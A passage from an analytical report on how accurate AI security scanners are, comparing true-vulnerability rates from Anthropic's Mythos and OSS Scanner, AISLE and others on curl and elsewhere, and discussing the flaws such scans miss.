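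The 94.2% covers only the 17% of candidates that the firms reviewed. They prioritised critical and high-severity findings, so the rate may be lower among the rest. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports on an outside examination of 27 findings. The model's severity rating was wrong for 14 of them, and too high in 13 of those cases.

Help Net Security finds stronger evidence for Mythos Preview's ability to exploit known flaws than for its advantage in finding flaws. In a test on 50 known vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the model turned a crash into a working attack in 181 of 250 attempts. After a scan of curl in May, Stenberg saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had, though he was judging by a single project. A model that is better at writing exploits can still reduce false alarms, because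 a working attack proves that a finding is real.

Some of the findings on Anthropic's dashboard are critical, including a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that let an attacker forge certificates for any host and another in the publishing platform Ghost that let an attacker read the database without logging in.

### Forty-five findings in curl

In October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. It sends its findings without human review, because that review had become the bottleneck in Anthropic's earlier work. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports a test of an early version in which penetration testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical in 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings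 or known issues, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

curl joined the service and on 5 November received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, with code to reproduce each of them. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg gives the maintainers' verdicts. They confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classified 36 as "just a bug". Three more were not bugs at all. The last was the reverse of the truth, because the patch it proposed would have replaced correct code with code that contained the flaw it warned about.

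So 4 of the 45 findings (9%) were false by one definition, and 40 (89%) by another. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but far too often labelled bugs as vulnerabilities. The reproducing code showed that curl misbehaved under certain conditions, but the maintainers still had to decide whether anyone would ever meet those conditions and whether an attacker could gain from them.

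Several differences between the 45 findings and the 97 could explain the gap between 11% and 88%. Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, where bugs are hardest to tell from vulnerabilities. curl's own maintainers judged the findings, and they had recently raised their standard, so they might have accepted more of the 36 a year earlier. The findings still made considerable work for the team. Two weeks after the email arrived, eleven of the bugs still needed a fix, and Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. In his 5 December newsletter, he reported another 25 findings, all of low severity, which the team had put off until after its next release.

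Other AI-assisted scans of curl had similar results. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned the code for Stenberg and sent him five findings that the report described as confirmed. curl's security team spent several hours reviewing them, then accepted one as a vulnerability, called one a bug and rejected three because curl's documentation already described the behaviour. In June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, listed 22 issues after a week's work. curl had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability by the time of Stenberg's newsletter of 12 June.

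In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg credits the security company AISLE with 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person has found in curl, and praises the skilled people who back up its tools. Fort (2026) reports on the company's own blog, in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, that AISLE sent 29 reports on one occasion in August and that six of them led to CVE numbers.

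The table sets out how differently these counts are defined.

| Reported by | Findings | Judged by | Counted as correct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6,376 from Claude models | Outside security firms | Real flaws, including duplicates | 94.2% |
| Pogorelec | 97 rated high or critical | Penetration testers | Findings that met disclosure criteria | 87.6% |
| Zorz | GitHub Security Lab's checked reports | Maintainers | Flaws that maintainers fixed | 95% |
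| Fort | 29 from AISLE in curl | curl's maintainers | Flaws with a CVE number | 20.7% |
| Stenberg | 45 from OSS Scanner in curl | curl's maintainers | Vulnerabilities | 11.1% |
| Stenberg | 22 from Trail of Bits in curl | curl's maintainers | Vulnerabilities confirmed by 12 June | 4.5% |

The sources also have a stake in what they report. Anthropic, Microsoft, GitHub and AISLE offer the tools or services they describe, and overloaded maintainers have a reason to set a high bar for what counts as a vulnerability. The projects are not a random sample either. OSS Scanner mainly accepts established projects that can already keep up with serious reports. curl has had years of audits and automated testing, so it has few flaws left per line of code, which lowers any scanner's precision. A neglected repository would probably yield a higher share of real findings but have fewer people to check them.

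### Flaws that the scans miss

Maintainers can measure how many of a scanner's reports are wrong, but not how many flaws it missed. Microsoft tried to estimate this by running MDASH on old versions of two Windows components. MDASH found 96% of the 28 flaws that the company had confirmed over five years in one, and all 7 in the other. With only 7 flaws, the confidence interval for the second result extends down to about 65%. The first result is partly due to an extension that Microsoft wrote for that component, which builds the log files needed to trigger its flaws. If any of these old cases were among the past vulnerabilities that Microsoft studied when it designed the agents, the test would overstate the system's performance further. Microsoft warns that the figures don't predict how many future flaws MDASH will find.

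curl supplies a more direct test. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in the code and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE's 29 reports followed within a day, and six of them led to CVE numbers. In November, Anthropic's own scanner found five more vulnerabilities, although some of the code may have changed in between. By early December, curl had 19 vulnerabilities waiting for publication with its next release. An empty list from two of the strongest scanners available had therefore not meant that the code was free of flaws, even in a project that people and tools examine every day.

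Many of the searches behind the duplicate reports on the kernel's list rely on the same few models, so they may also miss the same flaws. The duplicates are therefore weaker evidence that few bugs remain than they would be if the searches were independent.
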